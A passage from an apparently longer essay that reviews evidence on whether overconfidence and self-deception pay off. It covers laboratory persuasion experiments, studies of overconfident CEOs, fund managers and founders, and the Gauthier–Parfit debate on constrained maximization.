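In 2011, the psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers proposed a different reason for holding a false belief, arguing that people deceive themselves to deceive others more effectively. A liar has to keep two versions of the facts in mind, and the strain may show, for instance in hesitation. Someone who believes the flattering version avoids this strain because they have nothing to hide. People can deceive themselves in this sense by failing to take in unflattering information, without knowing the truth even unconsciously.

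This would answer part of the objection to Johnson and Fowler, because an accurate person who merely acted boldly would be less convincing. It would also answer the problem of mimics if sincere belief produces signs that a bluffer can't copy.

In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2017, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019), Schwardmann and van der Weele tested the idea with 288 people in a Munich laboratory. Participants solved visual puzzles in groups of four. Half, the contestants, then learned that they would meet "employers" face to face and could earn €15 by convincing one that they were among the top two in their group. The other half, who later played the employers, did not know this yet.

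Before any meetings, everybody privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, and could earn money by being accurate. The correct average was 50%, but the uninformed participants averaged 57.8% and the contestants 62.0%. Chance would produce a difference that large between the two groups only about 5% of the time. In a second experiment with 400 people, the contestants' estimates were about 5 percentage points higher after adjusting for test scores.

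But the incentive for accuracy was weak. A person with a true chance of 50% who raised their estimate from 58% to 62% would have given up only about one cent on average. The experiment shows that people inflate their beliefs when doing so costs them almost nothing, but not that they would still do it if it cost them much more.

Schwardmann and van der Weele tested whether confidence persuades by giving contestants feedback that was right 75% of the time, so luck made some more confident than others with the same true result. Each contestant then told each of four employers, in a single sentence, how likely they were to be in the top two. For each percentage point of added confidence, contestants stated a probability about 0.26 points higher, and employers rated their chances about 0.32 points higher. Among contestants who stated the same probability, employers still gave the more confident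 ones better ratings, so something in their manner seems to have helped.

At that rate, the 4.2 points of extra confidence from the first stage would raise an employer's rating by only about 1.3 points. The second experiment tested this last step directly by telling 100 contestants about the interviews before they estimated their chances and another 100 only afterwards. The first group did no better in the interviews. Its lead in confidence had almost disappeared by the end, perhaps because the second group inflated its own confidence as soon as it heard about the interviews. The experiments support each step in von Hippel and Trivers's argument separately, but they don't show that people who deceived themselves in advance earned more.

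### Choosing the evidence

People could deceive themselves by looking for good news. In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) ran one study with 600 people online and another with 100 students in a laboratory. Participants answered 30 general-knowledge questions, then wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well and estimated their own scores, with rewards for accurate estimates. Half wrote the essay before estimating their scores, and the other half wrote it afterward.

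Online, the two groups had almost the same average score, but those who started with persuasion estimated theirs 0.65 questions higher. Both groups underestimated their scores, the persuasion-first group by 0.60 questions and the other by 1.42, so preparing to persuade only reduced underconfidence. In the laboratory it produced overconfidence. The persuasion-first group overestimated their scores by an average of 1.26 questions, while the other group underestimated theirs by 1.56.

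Some participants could choose 10 questions and find out whether they had answered them correctly. In the online study, those about to write a persuasive essay had answered 80% of their chosen questions correctly, compared with 67% for those about to estimate their scores. The 80% was in line with the persuaders' results on the whole test. The difference arose because the participants estimating their scores, who were aiming for accuracy, checked questions they were unsure about. The persuaders picked questions that flattered them only in the laboratory, where their success rate on the chosen questions was about 12 percentage points above their true rate.

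Soldà and colleagues also predicted that persuasion would inflate beliefs most when people could choose their own feedback, but they found no clear evidence of this.

Soldà and colleagues' estimate of how much confidence helps is large but uncertain. For each extra question writers thought they had got right, reviewers' guesses rose by about 0.5 in the laboratory and 0.6 in the combined data. The online result alone was not statistically significant. The method assumes that the order of the tasks affected reviewers only through the writers' confidence, which Soldà and colleagues call restrictive. Writers who began with the essay may have approached it differently from those who had just been paid to be accurate. Writers also estimated their scores after writing, so arguing their own case could have raised their opinion of themselves. Schwardmann and van der Weele avoided this second problem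 by asking for estimates before the interviews.

### Scaring off opponents

Unlike an employer or reviewer, an opponent can respond to a show of confidence by not competing. In *Self-Confidence and Strategic Behavior*, Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013) had people state how confident they were about their scores on an IQ test before deciding whether to enter a two-player tournament that the higher scorer would win. Players were likely to enter when they had stated more confidence than their opponent, and very unlikely to when they had stated less. Men inflated their stated confidence when it was in their interest to deter their opponent.

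This is the clearest evidence so far of opponents giving way to confidence, but they were responding only to a number the player typed. A player who was not self-deceived could have typed the same number with the same effect. Self-deception gives an extra advantage only where opponents can look for signs of insincerity.

The chance to deter competitors can also create overconfidence. Brilon, Grassi and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Competition and Self-Confidence*, compared a setting where players gained by overstating their ability, because this could deter competitors, with one without that incentive. Overconfidence persisted in the first setting but vanished in the second.

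One reason was that players who won unopposed gained as much confidence as if they had beaten an opponent, while players who stayed out didn't change their opinion of themselves. Someone who bluffs successfully can therefore come to believe the bluff without being tested. In that case, overconfidence is a result of success as well as a possible cause, so finding that winners are overconfident doesn't show that overconfidence made them win.

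Players who received inflated claims also became more confident. *Strategic Competition and Self-Confidence* describes the claims as "contagious". This rise in confidence could eventually weaken deterrence, since opponents who think more highly of their own ability have less reason to stay out of the contest.

### What happens when others see through it

An overconfident firm benefits only if its rival knows that it will produce too much, whereas an overconfident job applicant benefits only if the employer mistakes confidence for ability. An employer who knew that applicants overrated their chances by 12 percentage points could subtract 12 points from every claim. Overconfident applicants would then gain nothing, and the adjustment would penalize accurate ones.

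Schwardmann and van der Weele tried to make employers more sceptical by giving those in a third of the original sessions a three-minute lesson in detecting lies. These employers seemed to respond to contestants' true ability instead of their confidence. But the effects of ability and confidence can be separated only by looking at contestants who received misleading feedback, and only 7 of the 48 contestants in those sessions did. The result is therefore too fragile to show that training removes the advantage.

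Schwardmann and van der Weele also cite a 2015 study by Thoma, in which men lowered their stated confidence to seem more likable when others could see how overconfident they were. Since Thoma recorded only what the men said, they may have still believed they were better than they admitted.

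## Do overconfident CEOs, fund managers and entrepreneurs prosper in practice?

Chief executive officers (CEOs) of large companies rarely take tests that would let researchers compare their guessed scores with their actual ones, so most studies judge their confidence by what they do with their own money. Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, classified the CEOs of Forbes 500 companies as overconfident if they persistently failed to reduce their exposure to their company's risks.

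### Judging confidence by stock options

Companies pay CEOs partly in stock options, which let them buy company shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. An option typically lasts ten years, and the CEO can exercise it (use it to buy shares) after about four. Suppose the fixed price is $100 and the share price has risen to $167. A CEO who exercises the option and sells the share gains $67, which he can invest elsewhere. He may gain more by waiting, but his job and much of his wealth already depend on the company, and he can't sell the option or legally protect himself by betting against the company's shares. Waiting therefore suggests that he expects the price to keep rising.

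The Holder 67 rule counts a CEO as overconfident if he hasn't exercised an option five years before it expires, even though the share price has risen by at least 67%. The 67% threshold assumes a fairly cautious CEO with two-thirds of his wealth in the company. The Longholder rule counts a CEO as overconfident if he still holds an option in its final year and the share price is at least 40% above the exercise price.

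Both rules are meant to detect overestimation. The trading models are about overprecision, which researchers usually measure by asking for forecasts. *Essays on CEO Overconfidence* (Yilmaz, 2009) cites a survey in which executives gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return. The actual return fell inside those ranges only 38% of the time.

Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2021) point out in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* that CEOs can have reasons other than overconfidence to hold options. Some don't mind risk, some want to delay paying tax, some have boards that won't let them sell, and some know good news that the market doesn't. The last explanation looks unlikely for most of them. Galasso and Simcoe (2010) note in *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation* that, in Malmendier and Tate's data, CEOs who held their options earned no more than they would have by exercising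 them and buying an index of large US companies.

A CEO might also hold options too long because he is bad at working out when to exercise them. Kaplan and colleagues tested this using assessments from a consulting firm that had interviewed more than 2,600 candidates for senior jobs for about four hours each. They identified 67 who became CEOs of public companies, nine of them Longholders. The Longholders scored lower on analytical skill, organization, work ethic, listening and openness to criticism, and on general ability.

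A bad decision by a Longholder may therefore reflect low ability. But even after Kaplan and colleagues adjusted for the CEO's ability, Longholders' firms tied their investment more closely to available cash. Nine people are too few to support either conclusion firmly, and the interviewers never rated overconfidence itself.

The measures also pick out different CEOs. *CEO Overconfidence and Collusion* (Giebel, Marvão and colleagues, 2026) compared Longholder, Holder 67 and a measure based on CEOs who buy extra shares in their own company, and found correlations of about 0.04 to 0.18 between them. Two studies of the same firms may therefore classify mostly different CEOs as overconfident.

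### How much better do their firms perform?

In a meta-analysis of 199 studies, *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained*, Burkhard, Siren and colleagues (2023) found that firms with overconfident CEOs perform better on average. Miao, Coombs and colleagues (2023), in the meta-analysis *CEO overconfidence and firm performance*, used 50 samples with a total size of 269,512. They estimated a correlation of 0.13 between CEO overconfidence and firm performance after correcting for measurement error, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.17. Performance here includes profits, growth and stock market returns.

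A correlation of 0.13 is small, since it means overconfidence is associated with less than 2% of the variation in performance. The correlation also varies a lot across settings. Miao and colleagues estimate that 80% of the underlying correlations lie between −0.07 and 0.32, so in some settings firms with overconfident CEOs perform slightly worse.

Some of this variation is between countries. Miao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 in countries whose culture they class as assertive and 0.05 in the others. They report similar gaps for seven other cultural traits, but these are hardly separate findings, because three of the traits appear to divide the samples in exactly the same way. Agarwal, Edacherian and colleagues (2025), in *Governance beyond borders*, analysed 116 effect sizes and also found that the relationship depends on the country. They looked at governance, board effectiveness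 and shareholder protection.

Overconfident CEOs might do well because they take profitable risks that others avoid, or because rivals give way to them. The meta-analyses offer evidence for the first explanation. Burkhard and colleagues found that strategic risk-taking accounts for part of the better performance. Miao and colleagues found that "entrepreneurial orientation", a mixture of innovation, risk-taking and moving ahead of competitors, accounts for about 0.05 of their correlation of 0.13. The remaining 0.08 could include the effect of rivals giving way, but it could equally come from firms' earlier success making their CEOs confident.

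### Innovation, mergers and other risks

The best-documented benefit is innovation. Galasso and Simcoe studied 290 large US firms and 627 CEOs between 1980 and 1994. When an overconfident CEO arrived, the firm's patent count, weighted by how often later patents cited each one, rose by 25% to 35%. Higher research spending explains only part of this increase. Overconfident CEOs spent about 17% more on research, but they also got about 28% more citation-weighted patents per dollar of past research spending.

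The increase was larger in industries with low profit margins, which Galasso and Simcoe treat as a sign of strong competition. They explain this with a model in which a CEO innovates to prove his talent but may lose his job if the innovation fails. Success is better proof of talent when competition is strong, because weak CEOs rarely succeed there. An overconfident CEO underestimates the risk of failure, so he is keener to innovate. The larger increase might also suggest that rivals were giving way, but rivals don't react to the CEO in this model, and the data don't cover whether they cut their own research.

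Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh's 2012 study also linked CEO overconfidence to more patents. An earlier version measured overconfidence by press coverage of CEOs as well as by the options they held, so the result is less likely to come from some peculiarity of option-holding.

More patents don't always make shareholders richer. *CEO Overconfidence and Long-Term Performance Following R&D Increases* finds that when firms sharply raised their research spending, their shares did well in the long run only if the CEO was not overconfident. This may be because overconfident CEOs invested too much or expected too much from their projects.

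Mergers are the clearest case of harm from overconfidence. In a 2008 study, Malmendier and Tate found that overconfident CEOs were more likely to make acquisitions that destroyed value, especially when they bought companies in unrelated businesses. They also paid more for what they bought, and the stock market reacted worse to their merger announcements. Such CEOs think the market undervalues their company, so they dislike raising money by selling shares. They invest too much when they have plenty of cash and too little when they need outside finance.

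*Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* reports that overconfident CEOs in the United States took fewer risks, and their firms did better, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 increased independent oversight of public companies. This is evidence against the idea that risk-taking is what helps these firms, since some of the risks had apparently been bad ones.

Overconfidence can also help or harm a firm depending on when the CEO arrives. *Overconfident CEOs in Dire Straits* (Kowalzick, 2023) studied firms trying to recover from serious decline. Overconfident CEOs who were already in charge made recovery harder, and replacing them helped. Overconfident successors improved performance, possibly because they were confident in changing the failed strategy, while their predecessors had been confident in the strategy itself.

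### Do rivals give way?

The commitment theory predicts that when a firm visibly hires a moderately overconfident CEO, its own profit will rise, while its rival's will fall if they compete on quantity and rise if they compete on price. Both firms' share prices should move in the same directions as their profits when the appointment is announced, provided investors can judge the CEO's confidence and did not already expect the appointment.

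| What investors expect from the new CEO | His firm's share price | Its rival's share price |
|---|---|---|
| **Boldness that makes a rival cut its output** | Rises | Falls |
| **Boldness that makes a rival raise its prices** | Rises | Rises |
| **Profitable risks that rivals don't respond to** | Rises | Little change, or a fall if the rival loses customers |
| **Costly mistakes, such as bad mergers** | Falls | Rises |

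Yilmaz carried out this test in a dissertation at Michigan State University. She started with 623 CEO changes at S&P 500 firms between 1996 and 2006. She kept 134 in which the firm announced the departure and the successor together and other news was unlikely to have moved the share price. For each successor, she calculated how much of the time he had held on to options that a cautious CEO would have exercised. She then measured how far the shares of the firm and its closest listed competitor moved relative to the market over two days.

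Investors reacted as in the last row of the table. When the successor's overconfidence was one standard deviation higher, the firm's return was about 1% lower and its competitor's was more than 1% higher. Yilmaz and Mazzeo (2014) later published the result for the firm in *The effect of CEO overconfidence on turnover abnormal returns*, and *Overconfident CEO Appointments* reports the result for the competitor. Both appear to come from the same research, so they are not independent evidence.

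Under quantity competition, overestimating demand could not produce this pattern, because a rival that knows about the overestimate cuts its output and earns less. Price competition could produce it if the overestimate is large enough. In the earlier example with similar products, a firm that overestimates demand by more than about 2.1 earns less than an accurate one, while its rival earns more. If its managers believe the 12 is 15, the firm earns 31.68 and its rival 35.28, compared with 32 each when both are accurate. Investors may have thought that the new CEOs had too much of a useful trait, or simply that they would waste money. Yilmaz suggests that competitors might gain customers from a badly run firm, or hope that its CEO would one day overpay to buy them.

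The result for competitors is fragile. It was only weakly significant until Yilmaz adjusted for how well the competitor's shares had done in the previous year, and both results faded when she measured returns over more days. She also didn't separate industries where firms compete on price from those where they compete on quantity, so opposite effects on rivals could have cancelled out. The fall in the firm's own share price still counts against the commitment theory, though, because the theory predicts a rise in both kinds of industry.

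Her evidence on who appoints overconfident CEOs points the same way. If owners chose such CEOs to influence rivals, boards with more independent directors should appoint them at least as often as other boards. Yilmaz found that these boards appointed them less often, though the result was only weakly significant. Overconfident successors were more common where the outgoing CEO was overconfident or also chaired the board, which looks more like a powerful CEO choosing someone like himself. They were also somewhat more common in less competitive industries. This would fit the second part of the pattern Yu predicts, in which overconfidence rises and then falls as competition increases, but the difference disappeared once Yilmaz accounted for the outgoing CEO.

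In her second essay, firms with more overconfident CEOs gained sales. One standard deviation more overconfidence went with sales growth 3.4 percentage points above the industry average. The gain was clear in industries with many competitors and absent in concentrated ones, where a single firm has more influence on each rival. (The essay's own conclusion states this the wrong way round, but its figures are clear.)

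This isn't evidence against the commitment theory, as adding rivals to the two-firm market shows. If one firm overestimates demand by 1 and its rivals see the error, its output rises by 17% when it has one rival and by 83% when it has nine, because with nine it starts from a much smaller output. If no rival sees the error, its output still rises, by 12.5% with one rival and 46% with nine. Bolder firms sell more whether or not their rivals give way, so a test of the theory has to look at profits or at what rivals do.

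Wei (2016), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Leaders?*, found that suppliers make more investments tailored to a firm with an overconfident CEO and stay with it longer. They respond more to the CEO's actions, such as keeping his wealth in the company, than to what he says. This supports one assumption of the commitment theory, that outsiders can recognize the disposition and act on it. But a supplier investing in a CEO's plans is different from a rival giving way to them.

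### Overconfidence and cartels

Rivals can also produce less because they have agreed to. In the two-firm market, each firm earns 18 if they form a cartel and make 3 units each, compared with 16 if they compete. Cartels are illegal, so members risk a fine.

Giebel and colleagues argue that overconfident CEOs are more willing to take that risk because they overrate their ability to hide what they are doing. Suppose the fine is 30 and the authorities have a 10% chance of catching the cartel each year. The average fine is 3 a year, more than the gain of 2, so a realist would refuse to join. A CEO who thinks his precautions reduce the chance to 5% expects to pay 1.5 a year, so he joins. On average his firm loses 1 a year compared with honest competition. But it has a 59% chance of going five years without a fine, which would leave it 10 ahead.

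To test this, they combined records of cartels convicted in the United States with data on 2,987 firms, 76 of which had belonged to such a cartel. Firms with Longholder CEOs were in a cartel in 3.4% of the yearly observations, compared with 1.2% for other firms. Adjusted for firm and CEO characteristics, the gap was about 3 to 4 percentage points.

Cartels with at least one overconfident CEO also lasted longer, an average of 9.96 years compared with 7.80 for other cartels. At any given time, they were 37% less likely to break up, or 15% less likely after Giebel and colleagues adjusted for industry, year and firm characteristics.

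These are only the cartels that the authorities caught. If overconfident CEOs hide their cartels less carefully, they will be more common among convicted firms even if they join no more cartels than other CEOs. Giebel and colleagues allow for this in their model, where an overconfident CEO may take fewer precautions because he thinks a few are enough. They compared convicted firms with similar firms that were never convicted, but they couldn't tell which of the unconvicted firms had secret cartels.

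Confidence could also follow from collusion. A cartel raises profits and therefore the share price, which makes the CEO's options more valuable, and a CEO who knows that prices are fixed has good reason to expect the profits to last. He might then hold his options and be classified as overconfident when he is only well informed. Giebel and colleagues tested whether overconfidence was associated with cartel membership in the following year or the previous one. Only the association with the following year was statistically significant, but the two estimates were nearly the same, at 0.005 and 0.004, so the comparison is little evidence of which came first.

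Their evidence from dismissals is stronger. Firms were less likely to be in a cartel after forcing out an overconfident CEO, especially if the successor was not overconfident. But a board might dismiss a CEO because it has learned of the cartel, and that discovery would also end the cartel.

If overconfidence sustains cartels, it raises profits in a way that neither the commitment theory nor the models of aggressive managers describe. Both firms produce less, and the rival does so because it trusts the agreement. The risk is also unusual because it falls partly on the executives, who can go to prison in some countries.

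### Did success make them confident?

The problem of cause and effect also arises well outside research on cartels. A CEO can hold a valuable option only if his company's share price has risen, so the CEOs classed as overconfident by the option measures run companies that have done well. A study that counts all other CEOs as not overconfident therefore compares successful firms with a group that includes failures.

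Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing only CEOs who had valuable options to exercise. Galasso and Simcoe did this by leaving CEOs unclassified if the share price had never risen by 67% while they held a suitable option. They also found no unusual trend in innovation before an overconfident CEO took over. Kaplan and colleagues checked that the other CEOs in their sample had options about as valuable as the Longholders'.

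Yilmaz's result on sales growth is more open to reverse causation. She scored CEOs by how far their options had risen above the level at which a cautious CEO would exercise them. With a threshold of 67%, a CEO scores about 0.5 on an option if the share price has doubled and about 2 if it has tripled, even if he behaves identically in both cases. Growing sales tend to push up share prices, so sales growth could raise the score, rather than overconfidence raising sales growth. She also found a positive association using the simpler Holder 67 measure, but that too requires the share price to have risen.

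Success does seem to build confidence. Among 39 successors in Yilmaz's sample who stayed for more than five years, the average share of time they held options too long rose from 4% before their appointment to 10% afterwards. Successors with shorter tenures showed no significant change. CEOs who last that long have usually done well, and they may credit themselves for it.

Many CEOs are overconfident, but this is weak evidence that their firms benefit, because boards may not replace them with more realistic ones. In 2011, Campbell and co-authors argued that moderate optimism in a CEO is best for a firm, which implies that boards should replace CEOs who are too optimistic. But Li, in *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection*, cites evidence that an overconfident CEO tends to be succeeded by another.

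### Who gains?

Shareholders can gain from a CEO's overconfidence even when he doesn't. Suppose a project costs 100 and has an equal chance of returning 220 or nothing. It gains 10 on average, which is attractive to a shareholder who owns a small part of many companies. A CEO whose career depends on this one project may turn it down. If he mistakenly thinks it has a 70% chance of success, he goes ahead. The shareholders then gain on average, but he takes a risk he would have refused had he known the odds.

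The same error can hurt them if the project is worse. If the true chance of success is 40%, the project loses 12 on average, but a CEO who overestimates that chance by 20 percentage points expects it to gain 32. Galasso and Simcoe suggest that the benefit to shareholders from innovation may help explain why overconfident CEOs are common despite their costly mergers. The CEOs did not benefit similarly from their own investments, because holding options for longer exposed them to more risk without a higher return.

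Fund managers, by contrast, can gain from overconfidence while their investors do not. Suppose two managers each run a $100 million fund and charge 1% of its year-end value. The cautious one earns 5%. The overconfident one gains 30% or loses 20% with equal probability, also averaging 5%. If investors add $200 million to a fund that gained 30% but withdraw only $40 million from one that lost 20%, the overconfident manager ends the year with $185 million on average and collects $1.85 million in fees. The cautious manager collects $1.05 million if his investors neither add nor withdraw money. The overconfident manager's investors have taken more risk for the same average return.

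If the losing funds close, a list of those still open will also show overconfident managers earning 30% and cautious ones 5%. A fair comparison has to include the closed funds and adjust for risk. Even then, a higher return would not show that rival funds had responded by trading less in the same shares, as they do in Kyle and Wang's model. Researchers would need data on the rivals' trades to test that.

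Success may also come before overconfidence among finance professionals. Yilmaz cites a 2006 study by Hilary and Menzly of analysts who forecast companies' earnings. Analysts who had been more accurate than the median over the previous four quarters became overconfident, and their later forecasts were less accurate. A fund manager with the same tendency would look most confident just after his best results.

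Founders usually own much of their business, so when they take a risk that is bad for them, there is no diversified shareholder to benefit. Much of the research that Miao and colleagues cite on overconfident founders is discouraging. These founders may start with too little money, make forecasts that are too optimistic, and fail to notice when the business is doing badly. Cain and colleagues also cite work linking overconfidence to unprofitable ventures and overly risky new products.

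Stories of successful founders can make optimism look profitable even when it loses money on average. Suppose 100 optimists and 100 realists could each start a business that costs 3 and has a 20% chance of returning 10. The average result is a loss of 1, so the realists keep their jobs. The optimists overestimate their chances and go ahead. Twenty of them gain 7 each, and the other 80 lose 3 each. Every successful founder is an optimist, but the optimists have lost 100 in total.

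## Do these results refute expected-utility maximization?

The optimists who lost money by starting businesses were following a standard theory of rational choice. An agent that maximizes expected utility gives each possible outcome a number for how much it wants that outcome. For each option, it multiplies these numbers by the probabilities it assigns to the outcomes and adds up the results. It then takes the option with the highest total. In that example, a founder who puts his chance of success at 40% instead of 20% expects to gain 1 instead of losing 1. He and the realist who keeps his job have both maximized expected utility. Starmer, in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, credits Bernoulli with first stating the theory, based on his proposal that people place subjective values on sums of money. Most economists ignored it until the 1950s, after von Neumann and Morgenstern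 had revived interest in it.

Expected-utility theory requires only coherence, meaning that an agent's preferences are consistent with each other and so are its probabilities. Economists who apply the theory to firms or animals often also assume that the agent's goal is its true payoff and that its beliefs are accurate. A payoff maximizer meets all three conditions.

An overconfident trader has inaccurate beliefs, but they can be coherent. Suppose he has good news about a share and puts the chance that it will rise at 70%, when the news justifies only 60%. He would pay 65 for a ticket that pays 100 if the share rises, and lose 5 on average. But he would pay at most 30 for a ticket that pays 100 if it doesn't rise. The two tickets together would cost him at most 100 and always pay him 100, so buying both can't guarantee him a loss. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch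 book, and only someone with incoherent probabilities would accept one. If he put the two chances at 70% and 40%, he would pay up to 110 for the same pair of tickets.

Staying both coherent and overconfident is harder. The managers who believed the 12 was 15 expected a price of 6 and got 3. They can blame a bad month, but if they think there is any chance they are wrong, enough bad months should change their minds. Their overconfidence can therefore last only if they are completely certain or keep explaining away bad results, and explaining them away is a failure to learn coherently from evidence.

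A spiteful firm does not have this difficulty, because there is no fact for it to learn. A firm that gives its rival's profit a weight of −1/3 will give up 1 unit of its own profit whenever doing so reduces the rival's profit by more than 3 units. It does this knowingly, and its preferences are consistent, but they are not preferences for its own profit alone.

The firm that always makes 6 units doesn't need preferences or beliefs. An observer could describe it as maximizing a preference for making 6 units, but could describe any behaviour in a similar way.

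| | Coherent | Goal is its true payoff | Beliefs are accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overconfident firm or trader** | Yes, if it learns coherently | Yes | No |
| **Spiteful, altruistic or vengeful agent** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Firm that always makes 6 units** | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

The two-firm market therefore gives no evidence that coherence puts an agent at a disadvantage. It does count against the argument from survival, according to which competition will leave only agents who pursue their true payoff and judge it correctly.

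### Maximizing by choosing the disposition

One defence of expected-utility maximization is that someone may still be maximizing at an earlier stage. An owner who cares only about profit and knows all the facts can hire a manager who overestimates demand. To choose the manager, the owner works out which error brings in the most expected profit, allowing for the chance that the rival won't notice it. This is ordinary expected-payoff maximization, with managers instead of output levels as the options.

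An accurate firm that can't hire such a manager or change itself earns only 16. But it hasn't chosen badly, because its rival makes 4 units and no other output would earn the firm more. The accurate firm earns less than the overconfident one because of what its rival knows about it.

This defence works less well when nobody chooses the disposition. Selection led the firms to a belief of 14.4, the same one owners would choose for their managers, but selection doesn't require any owners. It also doesn't maximize anything for the population, since it leaves every firm poorer. "As if maximizing" is accurate here only for one type at a time, with its rivals held fixed.

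### The case against maximizing act by act

The philosopher David Gauthier thought the theory was at fault. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) distinguishes choices in a fixed environment from choices in one that responds to the chooser. For example, suppose Jane wants to go to a party only if Brian stays away. If Brian's attendance depends on whether his father needs him to deliver pizza, Jane can weigh the odds. If Brian wants to go only when Jane does, each has to guess what the other will choose, and that choice depends on their own. Gauthier accepts maximizing in the fixed case, which includes perfectly competitive markets, but argues that it is self-defeating in the responsive case. Heifetz and colleagues' theorem makes nearly the same distinction.

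Gauthier's main example, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), is a pair of farmers. Your crops ripen a week after mine, and we each do better if we harvest both crops together. Suppose receiving help is worth 3 and giving it costs 1. I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, so once you have helped me, I gain nothing by helping you. If I always do what is best for me at the time, I will leave you to harvest alone. You know this, so you don't help me, and I end up with 0. If I were someone who returned help, I would get 2. Promising to help and then breaking the promise would get me 3, but I am a poor liar and can't sincerely promise what I know I won't do.

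The two-firm market has the same structure. An accurate firm would like its rival to expect it to make 6 units and respond by making 3. But the accurate firm would then make only 4.5, as the mimic did, because that earns 2.25 more than making 6. A rival that can see the firm takes every such gain won't make 3, so the firm earns 16. Over any number of markets, it does worse than a firm that passes up the extra 2.25.

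Gauthier's alternative was constrained maximization. As MacIntosh outlines the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire a disposition to cooperate with people who share it, because this brings the highest payoff one can get in practice, and it is then rational to act on that disposition. Unlike someone who is simply kind, a constrained maximizer still cheats people who would cheat.

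The argument works only if other people can detect the disposition. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can often, but not always, tell what their dispositions are. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers and half are ordinary maximizers. Constrained maximizers recognize each other with probability p and mistake an ordinary maximizer for one of themselves with probability q. They average 1 + (p − q)/2, and ordinary maximizers average 1 + q, so constrained maximizers do better only if p is more than three times q.

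### Parfit's reply

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit agrees that people can benefit from being disposed not to maximize, but denies that this makes the resulting acts rational. He adapts a case from Schelling in which a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe, and will probably kill the whole family either way. The man takes a drug that makes him obviously and briefly insane. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality" because taking the drug was rational but what the man does under its influence is not.

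On this view, the results do not refute the standard theory. Under that theory, people should do whatever will make their lives go best, even if that means changing their character so that they are no longer maximizers.

Parfit's strongest example against Gauthier involves threats. You and I are alone on an island, you have a bomb, and you make me your slave by threatening to blow us both up. I turn myself into someone who visibly ignores threats, which is my best chance of freedom. Then you forget that I ignore threats, and threaten to set off the bomb unless I hand over a coconut. I ignore you and we both die. Becoming a threat-ignorer was sensible, but it is hard to see how refusing the coconut could be rational.

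Gauthier at first said yes. He later held that nobody has to stick to a disposition once it has clearly failed to make their life go better. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, changes the story so that my disposition to ignore threats has already saved my life, and a rescue party has just landed. The disposition has then been good for me overall, so under the revised view I must still die over a coconut. Gauthier could avoid this by asking only whether the disposition is useful at the moment of acting. But that would also release people from promises they could secretly break, which he wanted to rule out.

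The same trouble arises in the two-firm market. Suppose a firm becomes disposed to make 6 units, expecting its rival to give way, but then finds that the rival is also fixed on 6. It earns nothing if it goes ahead and 9 if it backs down to 3 units. On Gauthier's original view, making 6 is rational even here. If rationality instead depended on whether the disposition is useful now, the firm could back down, but it could also cut its output to 4.5 once a more cautious rival had settled on 3.

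*Assure and Threaten* has a better test for this market. As MacIntosh (2022) summarizes it, Gauthier now holds that acting on an intention is never rational if one expects to end up worse off than if one had never formed it. Against a rival that makes 3 units, the firm earns 18 by carrying out its plan and would have earned 16 without it, so it should go ahead. Against a rival fixed on 6, it would earn nothing by going ahead and could have earned 9 without the plan, so it should back down. The test gives the sensible output in both cases, but a rival who knows about it can fix its own output at 6. The firm will then cut its output to 3, and the rival will earn 18.

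Parfit also rejects any argument that infers a theory's truth from the usefulness of believing it. He imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that an act is rational only if the person doing it is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. People would benefit from holding this belief, but it would still be false.

Parfit seems right about that inference, but Gauthier's argument still has a practical point. An agent that can only maximize act by act needs a device to bind itself, such as a drug, a contract or a strange manager. In the two-firm market, binding is worth 2, so a device that costs more than 2 isn't worth buying. A firm that could settle on 6 units and be seen to keep to it would gain the full 2 without a device.

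### Keeping a plan, or changing what one wants

Two other philosophers tried to get Gauthier's results without calling it rational to act against one's own preferences. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen 1988) describes an agent that adopts the best plan it can and then carries it out because it is the plan. McClennen argues that this agent still chooses the action it most prefers among those open to it, so it is not really constrained. Its preferences depend on the plan each action belongs to, and not only on the outcome. He grants that psychologists have documented many cases where people's preferences shift irrationally with context, but he suggests that some shifts are useful, and rational for that reason.

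MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, recommends changing the preferences themselves. His example is a nuclear power that wants as little harm as possible. It can prevent an attack only if it would really retaliate, but retaliation would add to the harm. MacIntosh argues that it should come to want retaliation for its own sake. It has a practical reason to acquire this preference, but once it has the preference, it doesn't hold it as a means to anything, so the failure of deterrence is no reason to drop it. At each step, the country maximizes according to the preferences it has at the time.

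MacIntosh considers an enemy already committed to attacking, whom no threat could have stopped. Retaliating would then be pointless. He concludes that the country should acquire a preference for retaliating only against attackers who could have been deterred. A firm could likewise come to enjoy high output only against rivals that notice and respond.

In the two-firm market, Parfit's firm makes itself irrational, Gauthier's acts on a profitable disposition, McClennen's keeps to its plan, and MacIntosh's learns to value each unit sold at 3 more than it brings in. All four make 6 units and earn 18 against an accurate, observant rival. We can't tell from profits which philosopher is right, because they disagree about whether making the sixth unit should be called "rational".

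They do differ over false beliefs. MacIntosh points out that belief should follow evidence, so believing something because it is useful is irrational by the standards for belief. He finds no similar standard that a useful change in basic preferences would violate. On that view, overconfidence is the wrong way to get the advantage. The firm that values each unit at 3 extra, like the manager with a sales bonus, behaves just as the overconfident firm does without being wrong about the price.

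### Choosing a policy

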